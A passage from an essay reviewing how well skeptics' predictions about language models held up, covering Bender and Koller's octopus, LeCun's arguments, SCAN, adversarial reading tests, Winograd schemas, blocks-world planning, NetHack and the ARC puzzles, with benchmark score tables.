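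Bender and Koller's bear example is more specific. They prompted a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about half the size of the largest one, with the emergency and printed the first five completions, none of which would have helped. One advised A to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. Another recommended placing the sticks over one's head to reach "a state of near perfect awareness".

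Branwen tried the same prompt on GPT-3 in 2020 and, with careful prompting, got reasonable-sounding advice. "To Dissect an Octopus" objects that recalling the National Park Service's guidance on bears is very different from devising a plan, and that a helper that needs such careful prompting isn't very helpful. The second objection no longer applies, because current chatbots give sensible advice about bears without careful prompting. The first is stronger, since many people have written about bear attacks and very few about coconut catapults, so a fairer test would use an emergency that nobody has described before.

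Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would have nothing useful to offer A, the person asking for help in their thought experiment. They were wrong, but there is little clean evidence of this. Most of it comes from GPT-3, because later chatbots also learned from human ratings, and many of them from pictures, and Bender and Koller had exempted both kinds of training from their argument.

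### Three plus five

Bender and Koller's clearest prediction is in an appendix. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" and generated five continuations. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other drifted into a story without giving a number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

The conference published their paper in July 2020, two months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 results. GPT-3 was a pure language model by their definition, because it was trained only to predict text. OpenAI's researchers tested it on 2,000 random problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic, with a few solved examples before each question. It got 100 per cent of the two-digit additions right, though these used numbers from 0 to 99 and so included sums as easy as three plus five. Its accuracy on addition fell to 80.2 per cent with three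 digits, about 25 per cent with four, and 9 or 10 per cent with five.

Memorisation does not explain GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers. The researchers searched the training text for the 2,000 test additions in two common formats and found 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculating an answer rather than recalling one.

GPT-3 also did well without solved examples. According to the scores collected in *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022), it got 76.9 per cent of two-digit additions and 34.2 per cent of three-digit ones right from the bare question. Solved examples may have supplied something beyond form, as Bender and Koller suggest a cue such as "tl;dr", which prompts a model to summarise, could do, but they can't account for these results. Web text may well never be pure form, since sums with their answers are arguably a kind of unit test,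 but in that case Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to any real language model. Their prediction was already wrong when it was published.

Bender and Koller's mistake was reasonable given the models they had, because extrapolating from small models would not have predicted GPT-3's ability at arithmetic. The second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time and scored below 10 per cent on every other kind of arithmetic problem it was tested on. Only the full GPT-3, which was more than 200 times the size of the model Bender and Koller had tried, could do arithmetic properly.

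Their test also had a flaw that a larger model would not fix. GPT-2 learned to continue web text, and a web page that contains the words "Three plus five equals" may be a joke or fiction. One of its five completions turned into a scene between Elsa and Olaf from the film *Frozen*. "To Dissect an Octopus" calls this going "out-of-task" and gives an example from an earlier study of BERT, a Google language model that fills in blanks. When BERT was asked to complete "A robin is not a", its top suggestions were "robin" and "bird". A false statement can be a good guess about what people write, so a wrong answer from such a model is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

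### Replies to the octopus

Most replies question what "understanding" means. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) is named after the mistake of treating understanding as a single thing. If understanding means knowing how words relate to one another, text is obviously enough. If it includes being able to act in the world, a learner obviously also needs motor skills and must connect them to words. The interesting disagreements are about definitions between these two, and the paper holds that a language model could in principle master language much as a person does. It adds that an octopus that breaks into a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of what communication is, so the story gives the octopus more than the argument allows.

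The comparison between O and a large language model is also open to question. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that the argument rests on an unstated assumption that the two are alike. O listens to two people chatting on islands, whereas a model is trained on encyclopedias, repair manuals and accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller can answer that O may listen for as long as it likes, but more time doesn't make up for the narrow range of things A and B talk about. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that the octopus test, when used as a real test, has the same severe drawbacks as Turing's, in which a judge decides whether an unseen conversation partner is human.

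Bender and Koller argued that a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs would be unable to point to the part of a photo that shows something cute. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more empirical reply, citing evidence that text alone captures more of the connection between words and images than they expected. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a vision model does the same for images. A mapping from one set of lists to the other can retrieve the right visual concept from a word. The two kinds of model evidently represent the world in similar ways, though neither was trained on the other's data.

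How far this counts against Bender and Koller depends on how researchers find the mapping. If they fit it to some matched pairs of words and pictures, they have supplied the connection that the thought experiment left out. The result would show that text carries most of the structure and that a little outside information can connect that structure to the world. This conclusion is weaker than "text is enough", but it still makes their claim much less important in practice, because pairs of words and pictures are easy to get.

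### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a similar prediction in January 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he said that text contains only a tiny part of what we need to know about the world. He did not object to neural networks or to learning by prediction. He thought it quite possible that intelligence is "just statistics", and called filling in blanks the best available route to it.

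LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table when you push it. He said this is obvious to everyone, and he believed that no text in the world explains it. He concluded that however powerful a machine you trained, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", "it's never gonna learn about this".

Text probably did contain enough information for a model to learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. Many physics textbooks ask students how hard they can push a cart before a block resting on it slips. A model can also combine things it has read separately, such as a waiter carrying glasses on a tray and a passenger's coffee travelling with the train. The prediction that models trained on text would not learn this was also wrong. Any current chatbot will answer that the object moves with the table, and will usually add that it may slide or topple if you push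 hard.

However, chatbots are poor evidence about what can be learned from text alone. Many were also trained on images, and some may have been trained on a transcript of LeCun's remark, which explains what happens to the object. GPT-3 is a cleaner test because it was trained without images and finished training well before LeCun spoke. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, it scored 81.0 per cent without examples and 82.8 per cent with them. According to the survey, the best earlier system, which was trained on the task, scored 77.1 per cent. OpenAI suspected that some of the questions had leaked into GPT-3's training text, so its exact scores are a little uncertain, but it had clearly learned a good deal of physical common sense from text.

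It hadn't picked up all of it, and neither had its successors. xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) informally tested GPT-4 by asking which of an aardvark, a branch and an electrical outlet was least like the others. GPT-4 chose the aardvark as the only animal, overlooking that a branch is alive too. Plenty of people might give the same answer, so GPT-5.5's many mistakes on the MechReasoner questions are more serious evidence of a weakness. LeCun correctly predicted this weak spot, but he was wrong that a model of any size would fail on his example.

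### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's other argument, from talks he gave in 2023, is about the way language models write. They are autoregressive, which means that a model picks one token, adds it to the text, and then predicts the next token from the longer text. Suppose that every token has an independent chance e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. An answer of n tokens is right only if all n choices avoid this, and the probability of that is

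P = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1 in 100, the chance of making no errors is about 0.37 over 100 tokens and 0.00004 over 1,000. A model with this error rate would almost never write a few pages without an error. Because of this exponential decline, LeCun thought autoregressive models could not become reliable without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is correct, but the value of e is a problem because e includes only errors that the model never corrects. Someone who writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and corrects it two lines later has not made an error of this kind. A language model can also correct its errors, because its earlier text is part of its input. If it corrects 99 of every 100 errors, e drops from 0.01 to 0.0001.

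| Length in tokens | Chance of success with no repairs (e = 0.01) | Chance with 99% of errors repaired (e = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.00005 |

Repairs at a fixed rate allow answers to be a hundred times longer before the same decline sets in, so they delay the problem LeCun described without refuting his argument. To avoid the decline, a model needs some way to check its work as it goes along. If a 1,000-token answer is split into ten stages of 100 tokens, then at the original error rate of one in a hundred, each stage comes out right 37 per cent of the time. If a reliable check follows every stage, and the model redoes any stage that fails, it needs 2.7 attempts per stage on average, or about 27 in all. It will then nearly always finish with a correct answer after generating about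 2,700 tokens, while a model that wrote straight through would succeed about once in 23,000 tries. With these checks, the number of tokens generated grows in proportion to the length of the answer, and the chance of success hardly falls.

Programming comes close to this ideal, because a model can run its program and see whether the tests pass. Models in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens and the model succeeds half the time, LeCun's formula puts e at about seven in a million. Models probably make many more mistakes than that and catch nearly all of them, though some may really make that few.

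The independence assumption is also unrealistic. Most tokens in an answer are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word, and the risk of error is concentrated in a few decisions about how to proceed. The argument wrongly predicted that autoregressive models could not stay accurate over long tasks. It still has some force for tasks with no easy way to tell a good step from a bad one, like planning a company's strategy. It is also debatable whether LeCun meant to include models with tools and reward-based training.

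### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion by April 2026. His account of language models now makes an exception for the areas where they have done best. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a "pure LLM" (large language model) does no search, meaning that it produces an answer without comparing alternatives. Some systems generate many candidates and have a second network choose among them. LeCun regards this as a primitive form of search and no longer counts such systems as pure. He also notes that a system can rate its own programs and proofs by running or checking them automatically.

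LeCun went further in *AI for the Real World*, speaking with Gamble, an investor whose firm backs AMI Labs. He said he believes in language models for coding and mathematics, because manipulating symbols is "the substrate of reasoning" there. For everyday matters that take some common sense, and certainly for planning, he said "they're just never going to get there". Bender and Koller had taken almost the opposite view. Their examples of what text could not teach included doing a sum and running a Java program, but they thought small talk would go well.

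This exception is hard to keep narrow, because a day's work on a large program involves breaking a goal into parts, guessing what each change will do and revising the plan when the guess is wrong. LeCun told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. If that were true, it is difficult to see how they could do this work, even with tests to correct them.

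LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has received on the order of 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, about as much as the text used to pre-train a large model. He assumes about 16,000 waking hours, with each eye sending the brain roughly a million bytes a second. He concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just training on text". But since the two amounts are about equal, his argument has to be that sight carries a better kind of information, which counting bytes can't show. Children born blind, who receive almost none of this data, still acquire language and common sense through their other senses.

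AMI Labs is building what LeCun calls world models, which predict the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. He spent about ten years trying to do this by predicting every pixel of a video, and says that he essentially failed. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you know that it will fall but not in which direction. A network that has to predict the exact picture wastes computation on details like this that nobody could know. His current design first turns the scene into a more abstract description that leaves such details out, then predicts how that description will change.

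In April 2026, LeCun said of current systems, "They are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world," according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). "Completely" is too strong for models that answer most of MechReasoner's questions correctly, though answering questions about a mechanism is much easier than operating one. He also called the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS." Whether he is right about that is still an open question. Whether training on text alone could be enough may stay open indefinitely, because the leading labs now train on images as well. LeCun does expect machines to match people in every domain eventually, but he told the audience at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path.

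## Controlled tests of language, common sense and planning

From 2011, other skeptics published sets of test problems, most of them easy for people, designed so that systems could not solve them through familiar phrases and lucky associations alone. The first systems tested on them mostly did badly.

### SCAN and the isolated verb

Someone who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately knows what "dax twice" means. Marcus and others who believed that thought requires symbol manipulation had long doubted that neural networks could do this. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, checked with a miniature language called SCAN. Its 13 words combine into 20,910 commands, and each command has exactly one correct translation into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes

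LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" means doing something three times.

Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of the recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and was then the standard design for machine translation. When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best variant got 99.8 per cent right. When they trained on commands that required up to 22 actions and tested on commands that required more, the best score was 20.8 per cent. In the hardest test, which was the closest to the "dax" example, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. The best variant then got 1.2 per cent right on commands such as "jump twice".

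Extra examples helped, but the networks needed a lot of them. A network trained on "jump" in eight different combinations could handle 38 per cent of the others, and one trained on 32 could handle 88 per cent. Lake and Baroni concluded that current models could not extract systematic rules from their training data. Most of the remedies they suggested were neural, so they were describing the networks of 2017 and not claiming that neural networks could never learn such rules.

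According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80 per cent of the commands in the test with longer commands contain a pattern like "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions and so never occurs in training. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues more broadly that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. Still, a person who knew "around left" and "thrice" could put them together. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), the newer transformer design scored 0 per cent on the longer commands after training on SCAN, while a recurrent network scored about 14 per cent.

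Scores rose when researchers posed the problem differently. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 for programming. Their prompts contained eight examples of how to break a long command into short ones. For instance, "look around right thrice" leads to "look right", then "look around right", then the whole command. Another 14 examples showed how to translate commands. The model worked through the pieces in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt, and got 99.7 per cent of the longer commands right, compared with 16.7 per cent when it was given ordinary examples.

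Size alone can't explain this improvement, because the parameters were the same both times. But the method needs a capable model, and an earlier model in the same series scored only 60.7 per cent using it.

The task was also easier than Lake and Baroni's. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover all of SCAN's rules, and one of them translates "jump left", so the model never had to work out how to use a verb it had seen only on its own. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of the field, adds that success that depends so heavily on the prompt may be fragile. This is less of a concern now that reasoning models break problems into steps without anyone showing them how.

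### A sentence that looks like the answer

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford University tested systems that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. One paragraph mentions that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. A leading system correctly answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The system changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

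A program wrote most of these distractors. It swapped names, numbers and adjectives in the question for similar or opposite ones, made up a false answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and answer into a statement. Online workers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. Models were scored on how many words their answers shared with the correct ones, and the mean score across 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 per cent.

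People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5 per cent, largely because the procedure tried up to five distractors per question and kept the worst result. With a single distractor chosen at random, people scored 89.2 per cent and the models averaged about 47 per cent.

Jia and Liang concluded that the models could not tell a sentence that answers a question from one that merely shares words with it. Higher scores on the ordinary questions gave little protection. One system's score fell from 80.0 to 34.2 per cent, while a weaker system's fell from 69.3 to 37.8. The field's main measure of progress therefore failed to detect an important weakness.

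Scores for recent models on the same questions are hard to find, so it is unclear how much size or new methods have helped. Any current chatbot will name Elway, but the example is well known and may have been in the training text. Jia and Liang contrasted their models' weakness with the opposite one, in which a harmless change alters the answer. GPT-5.2 showed this opposite weakness on one of the CLadder questions.

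### Trophies and suitcases

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement for Turing's test, based on pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas. The best-known pair consists of "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and the same sentence ending in "small". The word "it" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Readers see this at once because they know that things have to be smaller than their containers. A method that ignores the last word, such as always choosing the nearer noun, gets exactly one sentence of the pair wrong, so it scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing. People usually score above 90 per cent.

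In 2012, Levesque and two colleagues predicted that even a huge collection of English writing "would likely not help much" unless somebody had posted the answers online (quoted in *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). For several years the prediction looked right. Six systems entered the only contest, held in 2016, which used 60 pronoun questions from published texts. The best scored 58 per cent, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge and did no better than chance.

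Training on large amounts of text helped a great deal. Without any training on the task, GPT-2 scored 70.7 per cent in 2019 and GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent in 2020. The two models had similar designs and learned in the same way, so most of this gain came from scaling, although GPT-3's training text included some of the questions. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from Facebook, had already reached 90.1 per cent in November 2019, after researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained it further on WinoGrande, their collection of about 40,000 similar sentences written by online workers.

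Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, and Marcus helped write the "defeat" paper. Kocijan and colleagues admitted that, contrary to their predictions, large language models are very good at working out what a pronoun refers to. They also said they had been wrong to assume that this takes common sense, and they saw little evidence that the models had much of it. They had received the same objection at the start, before machines could pass the test. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding.

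There is good evidence that shortcuts explain some of the scores. In one schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and "it" has to be either repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so word association is enough to tell which noun "it" refers to. An earlier study had found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard set. Elazar and colleagues then deleted both nouns from every sentence, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". A version of RoBERTa still chose the right noun 61 per cent of the time. They also proposed giving credit only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the score for guessing to 25 per cent. Scored this way, RoBERTa got 79 per cent instead of 90 on the full sentences and 40 per cent with the nouns deleted, so shortcuts account for part of its success but far from all of it.

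Elazar and colleagues went further and concluded that models learn hardly any common sense in pre-training. Their own results partly contradict this. On the original schemas, with no extra training, the larger version of RoBERTa got 48 per cent of the pairs right and the smaller one 27, while the two versions of another model, ALBERT, got 58 and 13. But on WinoGrande's pairs, every model they tried was below chance. GPT-3, which they did not test, scored 77.7 per cent on WinoGrande's individual sentences without fine-tuning. Its score on individual sentences from the original schemas means it must have got at least 76 per cent of those pairs right, because each wrong sentence can spoil only one pair. Elazar and colleagues' conclusion was reasonable for the models they tested, but GPT-3, the largest model of the time, was already an exception.

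### Stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, gave GPT-3 problems about coloured blocks. In one of them, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The rules allow you to move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The shortest plan has four steps:

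1. Unstack the yellow block from the orange block.
2. Put down the yellow block.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack the orange block on the red block.

Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-3 did very poorly on planning tasks, which they described as "far beyond the current capabilities of LLMs". A follow-up by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), reported that only about 3 per cent of the models' plans worked and that the choice of model seemed to matter little. They took this as confirmation that language models cannot plan by themselves.

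The group also disguised the problems, to separate reasoning about the rules from familiarity with descriptions of blocks. In the disguised rules, which *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) prints beside the ordinary ones, picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", putting down becomes "succumb", and stacking becomes "overcome". The plan above becomes feast, succumb, attack, overcome. The logic is the same, so a conventional planning program does equally well on both versions. A second paper with the same main title, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems but only one of the 600 disguised ones. (Of 50 people who tried a planning problem, 39 found a valid plan.) Even when the group gave GPT-4 a key to the disguise, it solved only 10 per cent.

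The first big change came with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early large reasoning model (LRM). Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it within a week of its release in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar gap on problems about deliveries, 94 against 52 per cent. The model still had serious weaknesses. When random strings of letters replaced the names, it solved 37.3 per cent of the block problems. It solved only 23.6 per cent of ordinary problems that needed 20 steps or more, and identified only 27 per cent of impossible problems as impossible.

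Later reasoning models closed most of the gap, though the problems and disguises vary between studies. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 per cent of disguised problems without help. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides a comparison with GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model.

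| Model | Reasoning model? | Ordinary blocks | Disguised blocks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 35% | 0.2% | *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | No | 62.6% | 0.8% | Valmeekam and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 92% | 18% | *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* |
| o1-preview | Yes | 97.8% | 52.8% | Valmeekam and colleagues |
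| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | – | 97.0% | La Malfa and colleagues |

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran the most demanding test so far in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since added 2026 models. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps, and checked every plan automatically. The models had no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the best conventional planner solved 234 with half an hour for each. When the researchers replaced the names in the problems with random strings, Gemini solved 231. It still often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, so memory may have helped with those. On the four kinds it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than it had with the original names.

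New training seems to have mattered more than size. In the same test, GPT-3.5 solved no problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training in reasoning is the likely cause. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* provides more direct evidence. QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, did very well on both the ordinary and the disguised block problems. It typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens before solving a disguised one. Another model of the same size, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, solved 81 per cent of the ordinary problems and 8 per cent of the disguised ones.

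Recent models can still do badly on planning tests. La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 solved 33 per cent of disguised block problems by itself, and 100 per cent when it translated them for a conventional planner. It averaged 28 per cent across their four planning tests, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77. GPT-5.4's low scores may therefore be due to the settings used, which perhaps limited how long it could reason.

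Kambhampati's group was right about the models of 2022, but the general claim that language models can't plan is now wrong. By 2024 the group claimed only that "approximate retrieval", its name for what ordinary language models do, could not solve planning in a general and robust way. That claim has held up fairly well, since GPT-4.1 solved none of the 360 problems when they were disguised. The group had recommended adding an external program to check the plans, but further training of the network was enough. A conventional planner is still far cheaper for problems that can be written down formally. In the 2024 test, one took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, while o1-preview cost about 42 cents per problem.

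### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon-exploration game with long-term goals and levels that change every time. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held a NetHack contest between hand-written programs and neural networks. The organisers' report, *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), found that the hand-written, symbolic programs were ahead by a large margin. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus reported that the symbolic programs' median score was more than four times that of the neural networks. The winner, AutoAscend, has a set of strategies, each of which handles one kind of behaviour through a series of moves. It chooses between them by priority, as *LuckyMera* (2023) explains.

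The organisers concluded only that symbolic programs "currently" did better, and no entry of either kind came close to winning the game. The symbolic programs also had an advantage, because programmers had been writing NetHack programs for years and could build in what they knew, while a network that learns by playing has to discover it.

Piterbarg and colleagues later recorded which strategies AutoAscend used as it played and trained networks on the recordings. Their best network more than doubled the median score of earlier networks that learned only from recordings, and scored 25 per cent higher than those that also learned by playing. Better designs and training methods contributed to these gains, but scaling alone did not close the gap with AutoAscend or with expert players. This supports the claim that scaling alone was not enough for the networks of 2023. Comparable scores for the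 leading models of 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether they would beat AutoAscend.

### What a low score can establish

A low score on a well-made test is good evidence that the models tested lack an ability. To show that the method itself is limited, a skeptic also needs scores from models of several sizes with the same kind of training. If the scores stay flat as model size increases, further scaling probably won't help. Falling scores would be stronger evidence, and larger models did worse on some tasks.

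The Winograd schemas and the disguised blocks show why the trend in scores matters. Early models did little better than guessing on the Winograd schemas and failed almost completely on the disguised blocks. The Winograd scores then rose as language models grew, so scaling was a good bet. On the disguised blocks, every ordinary language model that Valmeekam and colleagues had tested by September 2024 still scored below 5 per cent, including one with 405 billion parameters. That was a good reason to expect that progress would require something new, and it did. François Chollet's ARC puzzles, which test the learning of new tasks, are one of the few other tests with such a long record of scores.

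Lake and Baroni tested networks with 25 to 400 units per layer, and the best one on longer commands had just 50. Larger networks evidently didn't help, but all of them were tiny and were trained only on SCAN. The result therefore gave little indication of what a network with billions of parameters would do after being trained on much of the web.

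## François Chollet's puzzle test of learning new tasks

If a system scores poorly on a fixed task, people can argue that more training data would have raised the score. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, designed a test to address this problem. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how skilled it is at a given task. By this definition, one system is more intelligent than another if it reaches the same level on unfamiliar tasks with less practice and less built-in knowledge.

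Chollet argued that developers can raise a program's skill at a task as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. He gave the example of a program with a table of video game situations, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and makes the move listed there. With enough entries, it could master any game that offers unlimited practice. But the added entries wouldn't make it any better at learning a different game, because they only fill gaps between familiar situations.

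His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found within days reliable ways to beat it.

Based on the evidence of 2019, Chollet thought deep networks were in the same category as the table. Adding ever more data to such a system, he wrote, "will not lead to generalization beyond the data the system has seen". He was therefore ruling out such generalisation for bigger networks trained in the same way. He was more cautious about deep learning as a whole, writing that no *existing* technique appeared able to approach his test, but that methods derived from deep learning might generalise better.

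### A puzzle to solve

The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 hand-made puzzles, each with its own rule. A puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" grid and an "after" grid. The solver must work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, getting every square right. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, which children have by about the age of four. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for them.

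The puzzle below has the same rule as one in *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), but with smaller grids. R is red, B blue, Y yellow, O orange and P pink, and a dot is an empty square.

```
Example 1                     Example 2

. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .      . . O . .
. . . . .      . Y . Y .      . . B . .      . O B O .
. . R . .  ->  . . R . .      . . . . .  ->  . . O . .
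. . . . .      . Y . Y .      . . . . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . P .      . . . P .

Test: what comes after this?

. . . . . . .
. B . . . P .
. . . . . . .
. . . . . . .
. . . R . . .
. . . . . . .
```

In one puzzle, the correct answer adds four yellow squares diagonal to the red square and four orange squares directly above, below, left and right of the blue square, and adds nothing around the pink square. Two people who tried the original private puzzles solved 97 and 98 per cent of them.

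### From GPT-3 to o3

The scores below come from Chollet and colleagues and from *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run contests on the puzzles. GPT-3's score is for public puzzles and the rest are mostly for hidden ones, so small differences mean little.

| Date | System | How it answered | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
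| 2020 | GPT-3 | Directly | 0% | – |
| 2020 | Contest winner | Brute-force search through programs | 20% | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Directly | Near 0% | – |
| 2023 | MindsAI, best contest entry | Network retrained on each puzzle | 33% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Directly | 5% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o with Ryan Greenblatt's method | Wrote and tested thousands of programs | 43% | – |
| Nov 2024 | MindsAI, best contest entry | Network retrained on each puzzle | 55.5% | At most about 10 cents |
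| Dec 2024 | OpenAI's o3, 6 attempts | Long written reasoning | 75.7% | About $27 |
| Dec 2024 | OpenAI's o3, 1,024 attempts | Long written reasoning | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The 2020 winner combined simple grid operations in a vast number of ways, ran each combination on a puzzle's examples, and kept those that turned every "before" grid into the right "after" grid. It had no neural network, and no neural network in that contest scored above 1 per cent. Together, the 2020 entries could solve 49 per cent of the puzzles, so a method that few people would call intelligent could solve nearly half of them. Chollet had warned in 2019 that such shortcuts might exist.

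GPT-4 used more than 30 times the training compute of GPT-3 and still scored close to zero. MindsAI did far better with much smaller models by using test-time training, adjusting the network's parameters on each puzzle's examples before answering it. Greenblatt left GPT-4o's parameters unchanged. He had it write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had it debug the most promising ones. This raised GPT-4o's score from 5 to 43 per cent.

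Before o3, spending more on computing made surprisingly little difference to scores. The best 2024 score was 55.5 per cent in the contest, where entries could use about $10 worth of computing for 100 puzzles, and 53.6 per cent on a parallel leaderboard that allowed $10,000. o3 scored 12 points higher when it used 172 times as much computing. At that higher setting it generated about 57 million tokens per puzzle, while ARC Prize could have paid a person about $5 to solve each one.

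The o3 costs are approximate because ARC Prize has revised them as OpenAI's prices became known. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first figure for the 400 public puzzles, which comes to about $17 per puzzle at the cheaper setting. At the later price per token, the same run would cost about $22 per puzzle.

### The second and third versions

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules. The best entry in that year's contest solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles at about 20 cents each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the 2026 contest, whose results came out on 4 December, four teams passed 85 per cent. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

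*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry of this class. Several copies of an open language model each wrote and tested programs for a puzzle, and another copy inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The model had 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four graphics chips without internet access. The entry scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder credits a combination of design, training and engineering choices, none of which would have been enough alone.

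ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal and has to discover them by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people new to the game, and 100 per cent means finishing every level with no more actions than the human baseline. The best verified score was 0.51 per cent at launch and 7.78 per cent in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

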